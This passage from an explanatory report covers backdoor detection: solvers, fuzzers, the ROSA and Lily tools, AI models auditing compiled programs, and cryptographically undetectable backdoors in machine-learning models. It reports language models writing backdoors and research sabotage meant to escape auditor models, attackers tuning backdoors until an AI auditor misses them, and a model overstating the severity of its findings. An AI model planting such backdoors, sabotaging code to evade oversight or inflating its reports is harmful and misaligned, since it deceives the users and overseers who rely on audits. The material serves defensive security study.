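- s2 = 3s1 + r2
- s1 = 77 or s2 = 77

The tool then represents each number with one Boolean variable per bit and writes the arithmetic as clauses. Since a digit is at most 9, s2 is at most 36, so it cannot equal 77 and the formula is unsatisfiable. To check a third request, the tool adds s3 = 3s2 + r3 and allows s3 = 77 as well. The solver can now return a trigger of three requests with the digits 7, 4 and 2, which take s to 7, then 25, then 77.

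The result for two requests was correct but did not cover longer sequences. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a guide to one such tool, explains that an unsatisfiable formula shows the program is safe only up to the bound, unless all its loops finish within that bound. *CBMC* (2023) describes a tool that can also check whether any loop could run past the bound. A server's main loop always could, because it runs for as long as the server is on.

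Sometimes a person can tell that a bound is high enough. In this example, s has only 256 possible values, so 255 requests are enough to reach every value it can take. This reasoning doesn't help with the 64-bit counter of failed logins, because the bound would have to be enormous.

Users of these tools also limit things such as recursion depth, the size of data structures and which functions the tool follows, as *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) explains. Any of these limits can hide a backdoor. For example, a tool that checks only files of up to 300 bytes will miss a backdoor that only a longer file triggers.

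### Symbolic execution

A symbolic execution tool runs a program with symbols in place of the input and builds a separate formula for each path through it. Whenever a branch depends on the input, the tool follows both sides and records the condition for each. In the backdoored sudo, one path has the condition that the password is "let_me_in". A solver can get the trigger directly from this condition, even if nobody would be likely to guess it.

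The number of paths can double at every branch. *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the image library libtiff, which reads a 16-bit number from a file and repeats a loop that many times. A tool that explores these paths may have to consider tens of thousands of repetitions, although a 300-byte test file has room for only 23 entries. The Symbolon system uses a language model to rewrite such code, here by fixing the number of repetitions at 23. Rewriting can change what the program does, so the system runs the inputs it finds with the rewritten code on the original program. In an hour-long test, the changes to libtiff raised the number of lines reached from 1,251 to 1,660.

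In *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017) tested three tools on 62 small programs. Each program contained code that ran only if the tool could get past a particular obstacle, such as floating-point arithmetic or a loop. Given five minutes per program, Angr succeeded on 21, KLEE on nine and Triton on three. All three failed every test that involved loops, parallel execution or cryptography.

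Many of these obstacles can be overcome. When Zhu and colleagues ran their system on 53 programs from this benchmark, it fully covered 50 of them, 38 more than ordinary symbolic execution did.

### Fuzzing and rare triggers

A fuzzer runs the program on many generated inputs, without needing a formula, and checks for signs of failure, usually crashes. If a backdoor responds to one particular eight-byte value, a random eight-byte input triggers it with probability 1 in 2^64. A fuzzer that tried 1,000 random inputs per second for eight hours would have about one chance in 640 billion of finding the trigger.

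Modern fuzzers improve on this by observing how the program runs. They make random changes to sample inputs, and if a changed input reaches new code, they keep it as a starting point for further changes. AFL++, a widely used fuzzer, can also guess a secret value byte by byte, or trace which part of the input the program is comparing and insert the expected value there. It can therefore easily find fixed passwords such as "let_me_in". But if triggering a backdoor doesn't cause a crash, AFL++ alone wouldn't flag it.

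### How ROSA recognises a backdoor

ROSA, the tool by Kokkonis and colleagues that compares a program's requests to the operating system, known as system calls, supplies this missing step. Since ROSA doesn't know in advance which inputs are of the same kind, it judges this from the code they run:

1. Fuzz the program for one minute and store a varied set of inputs as examples of normal behaviour.
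2. Fuzz it again for several hours. For each new input, find the stored input that took the most similar path, by counting the jumps between blocks of code that only one of the two runs made.
3. Compare the types of system call in the two runs. If one run made a type of call that the other didn't, report the new input.

For example, suppose a new input triggers jumps 1, 2, 3 and 4. Stored input A triggered jumps 1 and 3, and stored input B triggered only jump 2. A differs from the new input by two jumps and B by three, so ROSA compares the new input with A. If the new input triggers "read" and "open" calls while A triggered only an "open" call, ROSA reports the new input.

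If the first phase is too short, ROSA misses some normal behaviour and later raises false alarms about it. If it is too long, the fuzzer may trigger the backdoor and store it as an example of normal behaviour. With a one-minute phase, this happened in 5.56% of the test runs, but it never prevented ROSA from finding the backdoor.

### ROSA's results

Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 backdoored programs. Seven of the backdoors were real. Four came from router firmware by Belkin, D-Link, Linksys and Tenda, and attackers had put the other three into PHP, ProFTPD and vsFTPd. The remaining ten were artificial. One was the sudo example, and a researcher who hadn't worked on ROSA planted the other nine in popular software such as SQLite and Lua.

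ROSA had ten eight-hour runs on each program, plus ten more on the Belkin server with different starting inputs. It found the backdoor in 156 of these 180 runs (87%), and it found 11 of the 17 backdoors every time. It never found the Belkin backdoor from the standard starting inputs, but it did in seven of ten runs after the researchers supplied simple requests aimed at the part of the server that handles web addresses. The claim that ROSA detects all 17 backdoors depends on those requests.

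The average time to the first trigger was about an hour and a half, counting Belkin only with the special starting inputs. Averages for individual programs ranged from 89 seconds for Linksys to about five hours for libsndfile, a sound library. All 24 failed runs failed because the fuzzer didn't produce a trigger. ROSA recognised the backdoor in every run where the fuzzer reached it.

ROSA also raises false alarms, so a person has to check its reports, which takes about two minutes each. To have a 95% chance of seeing a real trigger, they would have to check seven randomly chosen reports on average and 31 in the worst case.

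Of four earlier tools for finding backdoors, only Stringer was still available and working. It searches a program, without running it, for fixed pieces of text that might be secret passwords or commands. Stringer found four of the 17 backdoors and left people an average of 308 pieces of text to check, but it was nearly 2,000 times faster than ROSA. The comparison may favour ROSA, because ROSA's developers assembled the benchmark and couldn't run two of the devices on which Stringer had originally succeeded. ROSA missed all four of the backdoors Stringer found in at least one run each, so it would make sense to use both tools.

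The benchmark leaves out xz, because a fuzzer can't forge the signature that its trigger needs.

### Checking each change

Developers can also look for backdoors whenever someone changes a program. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents a tool called Lily that fuzzes the new version for ten minutes. Lily reports an input only if it causes a combination of system calls that doesn't occur in the new version's normal runs and that the old version doesn't produce on the same input.

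Lily detected backdoors in 90% of runs on individual changes (commits) and 83% of runs on full releases. The false alarm rate was 0.2% for commits and 4.3% for releases. A project with 1,000 commits a year would therefore get about two false alarms from them, which seems manageable. Lily also helps people locate the backdoor. For the compromised release of vsFTPd, it narrowed 1,407 lines of differences to seven.

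Lily can't detect a backdoor that was already in the old version, and it can miss one in code that the fuzzer doesn't reach. In a sample of 337 commits, the fuzzer reached only about 32% of the relevant lines on average, mainly because the projects' existing test programs didn't exercise the rest.

### A trigger behind a stored hash

An attacker can defeat all of these search methods with a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input into a fixed-length value and is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. SHA-256, for example, produces a 256-bit value. The attacker chooses a random 16-byte trigger, computes its hash, and adds a line to the program that grants access to anyone whose input has that hash. A reader can see this line, but the program contains only the hash, not the trigger. Anyone who has the trigger can demonstrate the backdoor immediately.

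A tool can turn the hash computation into a SAT formula, but no known solver can find the solution in a reasonable time. The attacker already knows the solution because they chose the trigger first. Hash functions therefore seem to provide a practical way to produce hard formulas with known solutions, which NP-hardness alone doesn't provide.

Researchers have reversed only weakened versions of these functions. *Adaptive Restart and CEGAR-based Solver for Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions* (2016) describes earlier work that used a SAT solver to reverse up to 22 of the 80 steps of SHA-1, an older function, for messages of restricted size. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) reports practical attacks on versions of SHA-256 with 19 and 20 steps instead of the full 64.

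Fuzzing doesn't work either. AFL++ may find an input whose hash has the correct first byte, but that input is no closer to the trigger, because any change to it scrambles the whole hash.

The hash protects a trigger only if the trigger is hard to guess. In a SHA-1 example from Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the input is a single character. All three tools they tested failed on it, but Zhu and colleagues' system succeeded by trying the possible inputs. Anyone with a list of common passwords could probably recover "let_me_in" from its hash the same way.

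With a random 16-byte trigger, an auditor can't tell whether the program has a trigger. Suppose the program accepts only 16-byte inputs. There are 2^128 of these but 2^256 possible hashes, so if the author had stored a random value instead of the trigger's hash, almost certainly no input would match it, and the added line would be harmless. The harmless program and the backdoored one differ only in that stored value, and only the author can feasibly tell them apart.

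An auditor can still learn what the added line would do by assuming the hash check succeeds. Xu and colleagues note that analysis tools commonly avoid exploring inside cryptographic functions. A tool that skips the hash function and assumes a match can report that matching the stored value gives access without the correct password. Ordinary login programs also compare hashes, but they use the hash of the user's own password, not one fixed value that works for every account. That difference is enough reason to reject the program, even if nobody can produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

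## How well AI systems find backdoors and other flaws

An auditor who rejects a login program because one stored hash works for every account must have some idea of what a login program is for. Solvers and fuzzers can't detect this kind of flaw unless somebody specifies what the program should do. Language models are trained on a great deal of code and documentation and can often guess this, so they may detect flaws that no search would reach.

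Researchers have tested AI systems on backdoors that the researchers planted themselves and on bugs that programmers made by accident. A system that finds accidental bugs may still miss backdoors, because backdoors are designed to escape notice.

### Backdoors in compiled programs

People who buy a router or a commercial program usually get only machine code, which has lost most of the names and structure of the source. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the company Quesma that tests AI models on compiled programs. The team added backdoors by hand to open-source network software, including the web server lighttpd and the DNS server dnsmasq. They didn't try hard to hide the backdoors, and they expect that a skilled human could spot them fairly easily. The model gets the compiled program and free analysis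 tools such as Ghidra, which translates machine code into rough C. In most tasks, the model must give the address of the function that contains the backdoor, but it doesn't have to trigger the backdoor.

One backdoor in lighttpd ran any command that an attacker put in an undocumented header of a web request. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found it within five minutes:

1. It searched the program and its 26 libraries for suspicious text, such as "shell" and "backdoor", and found nothing useful.
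2. It listed the outside functions that each library uses. One library used popen, which runs shell commands.
3. It traced the call to a function named li_check_debug_header and translated that function into readable code.
4. It checked that the main program really calls this function.

The readable code also shows which header to send, so this audit produced a trigger without a search through possible inputs. The function's revealing name survived compilation, which must have helped.

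Models often failed on backdoors that were just as crude. Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the original test, passing 49% of the detection tasks, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 44% and Opus 4.5 with 37%. Yet Opus 4.6 missed a seven-line backdoor in dnsmasq even though it had examined the function that contained the backdoor. In a few tasks, models only had to say which of three programs had backdoors, not where the backdoors were. These tasks were no easier, although Grabowski and colleagues had expected them to be.

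The leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 26 models, and its best score is still 49%, which Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached. Models do much better when they reason more before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex passed 46% of the tasks at its highest reasoning setting and 9% without it. All these models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

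Grabowski and colleagues also gave the models clean programs, and 28% of the time the models reported a backdoor or some other problem that wasn't there. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly reported that one server ran the value of its "max-cache-ttl" option as a command, and gave a value that would supposedly trigger this. The server only treats that value as a number. Because the report named a specific trigger, running the server once with that value would have refuted it.

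For practical malware detection, Grabowski and colleagues want false alarms on fewer than 0.001% of clean programs, since most software is clean. On Quesma's leaderboard, GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest setting has a false alarm rate of 0%, but the whole benchmark has only 33 tasks. If the true rate were 0.001%, an evaluator would have to test about 100,000 clean programs to expect one false alarm.

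Models may also do better on this benchmark than they would on unfamiliar software. Columbia DAPLab, which built a competing benchmark called SRE-Bench, warns that a model can recognise a compiled program if its training data included the source code. SRE-Bench avoids this by using 19 private programs, which experts spent over 5,000 hours writing. BinaryAudit's backdoors were new, but a model that has memorised the ordinary version of lighttpd has something like a trusted copy to compare against. Quesma has also published all the tasks, so future models may be trained on the answers.

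### Backdoors written by other models

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models both write backdoors and look for them. An attacking model altered a correct solution to a competitive programming problem. The new program had to pass the original tests but give a wrong answer on one particular input, which the attacking model had to supply. An auditing model then read the source code, without its comments, and judged five times whether it contained a backdoor. The majority judgment was final. The team used 225 problems and 14 models.

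The attacking model had to provide its trigger, so the team could run the program to confirm that each backdoor worked. The auditing model had to judge from the code alone, without the trigger.

Even the strongest attackers won little more than half of their games against the weakest auditors. The auditors didn't necessarily detect a backdoor in every game they won, because an attacker that failed in all five attempts to produce a working backdoor lost before the auditor read anything.

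The team rated each model separately as attacker and as auditor, using the Elo system from chess. If the auditor's rating is G and the attacker's is H, the auditor's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives the higher-rated side about 91%. The attacking ratings rose steeply with general ability, which the team measured by the models' scores on a public leaderboard, while the auditing ratings hardly rose. The stronger attackers won more often only because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape detection.

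The results are weak evidence about real audits in late 2026. The team ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and the strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoors were often obvious to humans and simpler than real attacks, which can involve many files. The auditors read only programs with working backdoors, so an auditor that flagged everything would have won every game.

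### Sabotaged research code

Auditing Sabotage Bench contains nine machine-learning research codebases, each with an honest version that reproduces a known finding and one or two sabotaged versions that change the result. In one case, the honest version reproduces the finding that a language model prompted to like owls can pass this preference on to another model through training data that consists only of numbers. The sabotaged version uses different animals and a tenth of the data, and the effect disappears. Sabotage like this needs no trigger and affects every run, so it isn't a backdoor, but the auditor still has to find a deliberate flaw in code that looks legitimate.

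Each auditor received a paper and a codebase that had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. The auditor could run experiments, then estimated the probability of sabotage and proposed up to five fixes in order of preference. The best auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.77.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well an auditor ranks sabotaged code above honest code. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Suppose an auditor gives two sabotaged codebases scores of 65% and 90%, and three honest ones 20%, 60% and 70%. The sabotaged codebase scores higher in five of the six possible sabotaged-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

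Gemini's first proposed fix was correct for 42% of the sabotaged codebases, and at least one of its five proposed fixes was correct for 53%. Human auditors, who had two hours and help from language models, did about as well at proposing fixes (38% and 54%), but their AUROC was only 0.68. When the sabotage consisted of plain errors in code or mathematics, Gemini's five fixes almost always included the correct one.

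AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a good AUROC doesn't mean that the probabilities are reliable. Gemini gave most codebases, including honest ones, a probability of sabotage above 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 usually stayed below 50%, even when it had proposed the correct fix. An auditor who rejected code rated above 50% would get many false alarms with Gemini, and would accept some sabotaged code with Opus 4.6 even though the model had already located the sabotage.

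The benchmark's developers also had Claude Opus 4.6 write sabotage. The best auditors found this sabotage easier to repair, with a correct first fix in 68% of cases, but no easier to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.80. All these figures come from only nine codebases, so small differences between auditors may not mean much.

### Known bugs, with and without the rule

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* describes an experiment that measured how much a specification helps a model find bugs. Anthropic's researchers collected 21 logic bugs, disclosed between 2016 and 2026, in SQLite (a database) and three libraries for images and compression. A logic bug breaks a rule that the program should follow (an invariant), often without causing a crash. The model received the source code from before each bug was fixed. In "blind" trials it had to work out the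 invariant itself, while in "informed" trials the researchers supplied it.

The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run and had three runs per bug. A bug counted as found if any of these inputs produced different results in the code before and after the fix. The researchers could therefore grade the results automatically, with the fixed version as the trusted copy. They assumed that a model whose input worked had understood the bug, although an input can work by luck.

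Four methods were tested with the model Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model read the code and used tools to check suspected flaws. In an informal correctness proof, it wrote a prose argument that the code obeyed the invariant, and a failed step could point to a bug. The third method combined the model with fuzzing, and the fourth combined it with symbolic execution.

| Method | Bugs found without the invariant | Bugs found with the invariant |
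| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing with a language model | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution with a language model | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21, of which the engine confirmed 2 |

Telling the model exactly which invariant the code broke nearly doubled the success rate of code review and more than doubled that of informal proofs. An ordinary specification wouldn't help as much, because it might contain hundreds of rules, most of which the code obeys. Anthropic's researchers describe forming a hypothesis from the source code alone as a continuing challenge.

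Fuzzing did badly here, but a model can make it more useful by inferring the rules a program should follow. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, in which a model adds these rules to the program as assertions, lines of code that raise an error if a condition is false. An assertion might check that two parts of an audio program agree on the number of channels. A fuzzer then looks for inputs that break an assertion, so it can detect violations that would otherwise cause no error. On two benchmarks, Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more bugs than leading AI agents, including the winner of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. If the model infers the wrong rule, however, the system will report correct code as broken.

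### Better models or better memories?

Anthropic also compared nine of its models on the 21 bugs, using code review without the invariant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Since many of the bugs were public before the newer models were trained, some of this improvement could come from memory.

To check what each model remembered, the researchers asked it about the bugs without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 recalled none. Sonnet 5 appeared to recall three, but it claimed to remember invented bugs about as often as real ones. Opus 5 and later models each recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, and at most one of the 11 disclosed after that.

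There were nine bugs that no model recalled. Of these, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, so memory can't explain all of the improvement. The totals imply that Mythos 5.2 found ten of the other 12, a much higher rate. But Opus 4.5 also did better on those 12, finding four even though it recalled none of them, so the nine may just be harder to find. With so few bugs, it's hard to say how much memory contributed.

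Bugs that nobody had reported before are better evidence, because a model can't have memorized the answer. The benchmark runs found 316 further bugs in the old versions of the four projects, according to a language model that the researchers used to verify them. Developers had already fixed or learned of 189, which left 127 for Anthropic to report.

In a separate round, Anthropic's researchers found new bugs in current software. One in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks firmware, could have let the chip run unverified firmware. Using informal proofs, the researchers also found more than 100 bugs in the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which decides whether programs are safe to run inside the kernel. Bugs in a verifier matter for auditing in general because they can make it approve unsafe code.

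### Claude Mythos Preview on real software

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access to only about 50 organisations. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says the model's finds include a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. According to Anthropic, engineers without security training asked the model in the evening to find ways to run their own code on a remote machine, and had a complete exploit by morning. CyberScoop reported Anthropic's claim that the access programme had uncovered over 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in its first month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs.

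Mythos Preview also scanned open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the totals as of 22 May:

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Possible vulnerabilities reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 |
| Reports sent to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 |
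| Reports acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 |
| Fixes made in the projects | 97 |

The firms judged 90.8% of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but Echo, the security company that collected these figures, doubts that Anthropic sent them a random sample. If Anthropic sent the most convincing findings first, the other 21,119 will contain a larger share of false alarms.

Mythos Preview did much worse on curl, a popular download tool. Elektroniktidningen's *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos* reports that curl's developers rejected four of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities the model flagged and rated the fifth as low-severity. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, though he considers AI tools in general far better than older code analysers. Experts using other AI tools had already removed two or three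 hundred bugs from curl, so Mythos Preview may have had little left to find.

The model also tended to overstate the severity of its findings. Of 27 that received an official vulnerability number, it rated eight as critical, but outside experts and maintainers agreed on only one of these. It rated 13 of the 27 too high and one too low. In the workflow software Temporal, for example, it reported a flaw as critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use it. A flaw's severity can depend on how people install and run the program, which the source code may not show.

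### Confirming a report

A maintainer can spend hours on a false report that took the model's user very little effort to produce. Grabowski and colleagues note that curl stopped paying for bug reports partly because so many AI-generated ones were nonsense. A report that includes a working exploit is much easier to check, because the maintainer can run the exploit.

The security company Theori applied this test to code written by AI agents. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports that Theori had five models build 28 applications, then scanned them with its own testing platform, which produced 8,827 detections. Theori merged duplicates and tried to build an exploit for each remaining detection, which left 434 confirmed findings.

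The 434 are about 5% of the raw detections. Many of the other reports were duplicates, and some may be real flaws for which Theori couldn't build a working exploit as proof, so the remaining 95% were not necessarily wrong.

Building an exploit can be hard, though AI models have become much better at it. Anthropic gave models 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and five attempts at each. Mythos Preview produced an exploit that ran arbitrary code in 181 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 did so in two. As Help Net Security points out, each attempt started from a crash that had already been found, and the test left out some of Firefox's protections, including the sandbox that isolates web pages. The test therefore measured how well models can demonstrate a flaw, not how well they can find one.

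Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to search open-source projects and found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities that people then verified. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Bott hittar buggar på löpande band på egen hand*, Anthropic restricted the search to memory errors, partly because reports of them are relatively easy to verify. Almost no program should read or write memory that doesn't belong to it, so reviewers don't need a separate rule for each project. Most backdoors use memory correctly, so a search like this would miss them.

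Recognising other flaws requires a judgement about what the program is for. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits*, Peter Stöckli of GitHub gives the example of a library function that runs commands. The library's developers may have intended this, and the function is an exploitable vulnerability only if untrusted data can reach it when it shouldn't. At GitHub's Security Lab, a researcher checks every AI finding and sends it to the maintainers with a demonstration. Stöckli says developers fix 95% of the problems his team reports.

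A failing test can confirm a bug only if the test itself is right. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that reads Python code and its documentation, infers general properties that the code should have, and tests them on many generated inputs. A typical property is that compressing a file and then decompressing it gives back the original. One input that breaks the property shows that the code doesn't have it. But the agent may have inferred a property that the documentation never promised, in which case the code isn't wrong.

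People therefore had to decide whether the agent's findings were really bugs. Anthropic describes sending the highest-priority ones to three expert reviewers, who spent an average of one hour on each. The team discarded findings that any reviewer was unsure about, then checked the rest before reporting them. Running the failing test takes moments, so the reviewers must have spent nearly all of that hour working out what the code should do.

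An audit that kept only findings with a working exploit would discard some real backdoors along with the false alarms. Only the attacker could have sent a valid trigger to the xz backdoor, and only its author can trigger a backdoor that checks its input against the hash of a random value.

### What it means when an auditor finds nothing

Users mostly want to know how likely a program is to be clean if the auditor didn't flag it. The detection rate doesn't answer this by itself, because the answer also depends on how often the auditor flags clean programs and on how common backdoors are. If d is the detection rate, f is the false alarm rate and p is the share of programs with a backdoor, the chance that an unflagged program has a backdoor is:

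(1 − d)p / ((1 − d)p + (1 − f)(1 − p))

Quesma gives both rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro (d = 49%, f = 17%) and for GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest setting (d = 46%, f = 0%). Suppose each model audits 10,000 programs, 100 of which have a backdoor, and performs as it did on the benchmark. For simplicity, a backdoor counts as flagged only if the model passed the task, which usually meant locating the backdoor.

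| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored programs flagged | 49 | 46 |
| Backdoored programs missed | 51 | 54 |
| Clean programs flagged | 1,683 | 0 |
| Clean programs not flagged | 8,217 | 9,900 |
| Chance that a flagged program has a backdoor | 2.8% | 100% |
| Chance that an unflagged program has a backdoor | 0.62% | 0.54% |

If 1% of programs have a backdoor, a program that an auditor doesn't flag is more than 99% likely to be clean, even though Gemini and GPT-5.2-Codex each miss over half of the backdoors. This is mostly because an unaudited program is already 99% likely to be clean. If half of the programs had a backdoor, an unflagged program would still have a 38% chance of containing one if Gemini audited it, and a 35% chance if GPT-5.2-Codex did.

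In this example, a program that GPT-5.2-Codex passes is slightly more likely to be clean than one that Gemini passes, even though GPT-5.2-Codex has a lower detection rate. Gemini wrongly flags many clean programs, so the backdoors it misses make up a larger share of the programs it passes.

For accidental bugs, the chance that unflagged code is clean is usually much lower, because large programs contain many bugs. Anthropic's 316 extra findings came from old versions of only four projects. A model could have found every bug on the benchmark and still missed hundreds of others in the same code.

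An auditor's detection rate on a benchmark may not apply to the program that a user cares about. Benchmarks contain only bugs that somebody managed to find or backdoors that the benchmark's developers thought to plant. Nobody can count the flaws that everyone has missed, so nobody knows what share of them an auditor would find.

With backdoors, the attacker can make this worse by running the same AI model on the program before releasing it and rewriting the backdoor until the model no longer flags it. Suppose every attacker did this with Gemini, so that its detection rate fell to zero while its false alarms stayed the same. In the example with 100 backdoors in 10,000 programs, an unflagged program would then have a 1.2% chance of containing a backdoor, slightly higher than the 1% for an unaudited program.

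## Backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect

An attacker who rewrites a backdoor until Gemini stops flagging it has evaded only one auditor, and a newer model may still detect it. Cryptographers have tried to design backdoors that every efficient auditor would miss, including auditors not yet built. Most of their proofs are conditional, showing that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

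### What NP-hardness lacks

An attacker could try to hide a backdoor by building a SAT formula into the program, as in the login program P_φ. The attacker would use a satisfiable formula, and honest developers would use an unsatisfiable one. The NP-hardness of SAT does not guarantee that efficient auditors will fail to tell the two apart, because it concerns the worst case and the formulas actually used may be easy to solve.

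*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) explains why this fails. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some formula, but different algorithms may fail on different formulas. The attacker needs a single formula on which they all fail, and none exists, because for any satisfiable formula there is a trivial algorithm that has a satisfying assignment built in and only has to check it.

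The attacker can get around this by choosing the formula at random, so that no auditor has the answer prepared. But P ≠ NP might not guarantee that the attacker can generate formulas that are hard on average and also know their solutions, so cryptographers make a stronger assumption, usually that one-way functions exist.

A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. If someone picks a random n-bit input x and reveals f(x), any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input with that output. A chance is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every fixed c, so 1/2^n is negligible but 1/n^10 isn't. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved the converse.

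Cryptographers can build two useful tools from any one-way function. The first, a pseudorandom generator, stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from random bits. If it turns 128 bits into 256, then, as with the stored hash, a truly random string almost certainly has no seed, and only the person who produced a string can feasibly tell whether it has one. Whether a string has a seed is therefore the kind of question the SAT plan needed, one that is hard on average but has a witness already known to the person who set it.

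The other tool is a digital signature scheme, like the one in the xz backdoor. Under the standard definition of security, a forger who has the public key and can request signatures on any messages they like must still have only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message.

### Black-box and white-box undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the definitions that later researchers have used. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. A dishonest company could add a backdoor, then charge customers to tell them how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan.

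The definition involves three algorithms. Train produces an honest model. Backdoor produces a model and a secret key. Activate uses the key to change any input slightly so that the backdoored model gives the opposite answer. Unlike the backdoored sudo, which had a single password, the model therefore has a trigger close to every input.

An auditor receives a model that came from either Train or Backdoor and decides whether to flag it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every polynomial-time auditor, this difference is negligible:

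|Pr[flags a model from Backdoor] − Pr[flags a model from Train]|

The two probabilities are the auditor's detection rate d and false alarm rate f. An auditor who flags 30% of backdoored models must also flag almost exactly 30% of models without backdoors. When d equals f, the formula gives p for the chance that an unflagged program has a backdoor, which is the same as before the audit.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient auditor can detect it by submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. It is white-box undetectable, a much stronger property, if that holds even when the auditor can also read the complete model, including every weight. Testing the model's accuracy doesn't reveal either kind of backdoor, because an efficient auditor could run that test.

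Both definitions compare the backdoored model with the output of a particular honest procedure. A backdoor that is undetectable among models from one procedure could be obvious among models from another.

### A backdoor that checks signatures

If one-way functions exist, a dishonest trainer can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any model. Goldwasser and colleagues divide the input into a message, one bit for the answer the attacker wants, and some unimportant bits that can hold a signature. The backdoored model checks whether the unimportant bits contain a valid signature of the rest of the input. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves like the original model. To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs the rest of the input and writes the signature into the unimportant bits.

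The original and backdoored models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. An auditor who observes a difference without having the private key must therefore have forged a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, an efficient auditor can do this with only negligible probability.

As with xz, reading the model doesn't help an auditor find a trigger, because the model contains the public key but not the private key. But the auditor can still see the signature check, so this backdoor isn't white-box undetectable, and the theorem wouldn't have helped Jia Tan hide the code.

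The black-box auditor in the theorem also sees only the model's answers. Checking a signature takes time, so an auditor who measures response times, as Freund did, has evidence that the theorem doesn't cover.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that their backdoor is non-replicable, meaning that seeing examples of triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. Each signature covers one message, so an observer could resubmit a loan application they had seen but couldn't add a working trigger to a different one.

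### A backdoor in the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve white-box undetectability for a much smaller class of models. Their main example is a method called random Fourier features, which uses a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has a list g of random numbers from a normal distribution and a random offset b. It multiplies each number in the input x by the matching number in g, adds up the results to get ⟨g, x⟩, and outputs

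cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

Training sets only the weight of each unit and never changes g or b. The model's answer is the sign of the weighted sum.

Adding 1 to the bracketed total leaves the cosine unchanged, while adding ½ reverses its sign. The attacker picks a secret vector s, then draws each g so that ⟨g, s⟩ is extremely close to a half-integer, such as −1.5 or 2.5. Adding s to an input then reverses the sign of every unit's output. This changes the model's answer unless the input was very close to the boundary between the two answers. For example, a unit with a total of 0.1 outputs about 0.81. If ⟨g, s⟩ is 2.5, adding s raises the total to 2.6, and the unit outputs about −0.81.

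Geometrically, the attacker's lists lie in thin parallel layers, called Gaussian pancakes, at right angles to s. Anyone who knows s can see the layers immediately. Without s, an auditor would have to find the direction of s among all the directions in a space with perhaps thousands of dimensions.

Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that distinguishing such layers from ordinary normal samples is at least as hard as some well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One of these problems is estimating the shortest distance between two points of the grid. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently, and have based new encryption standards on them.

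Now suppose that some auditor could detect the backdoor. Anyone could use that auditor to solve the pancake problem:

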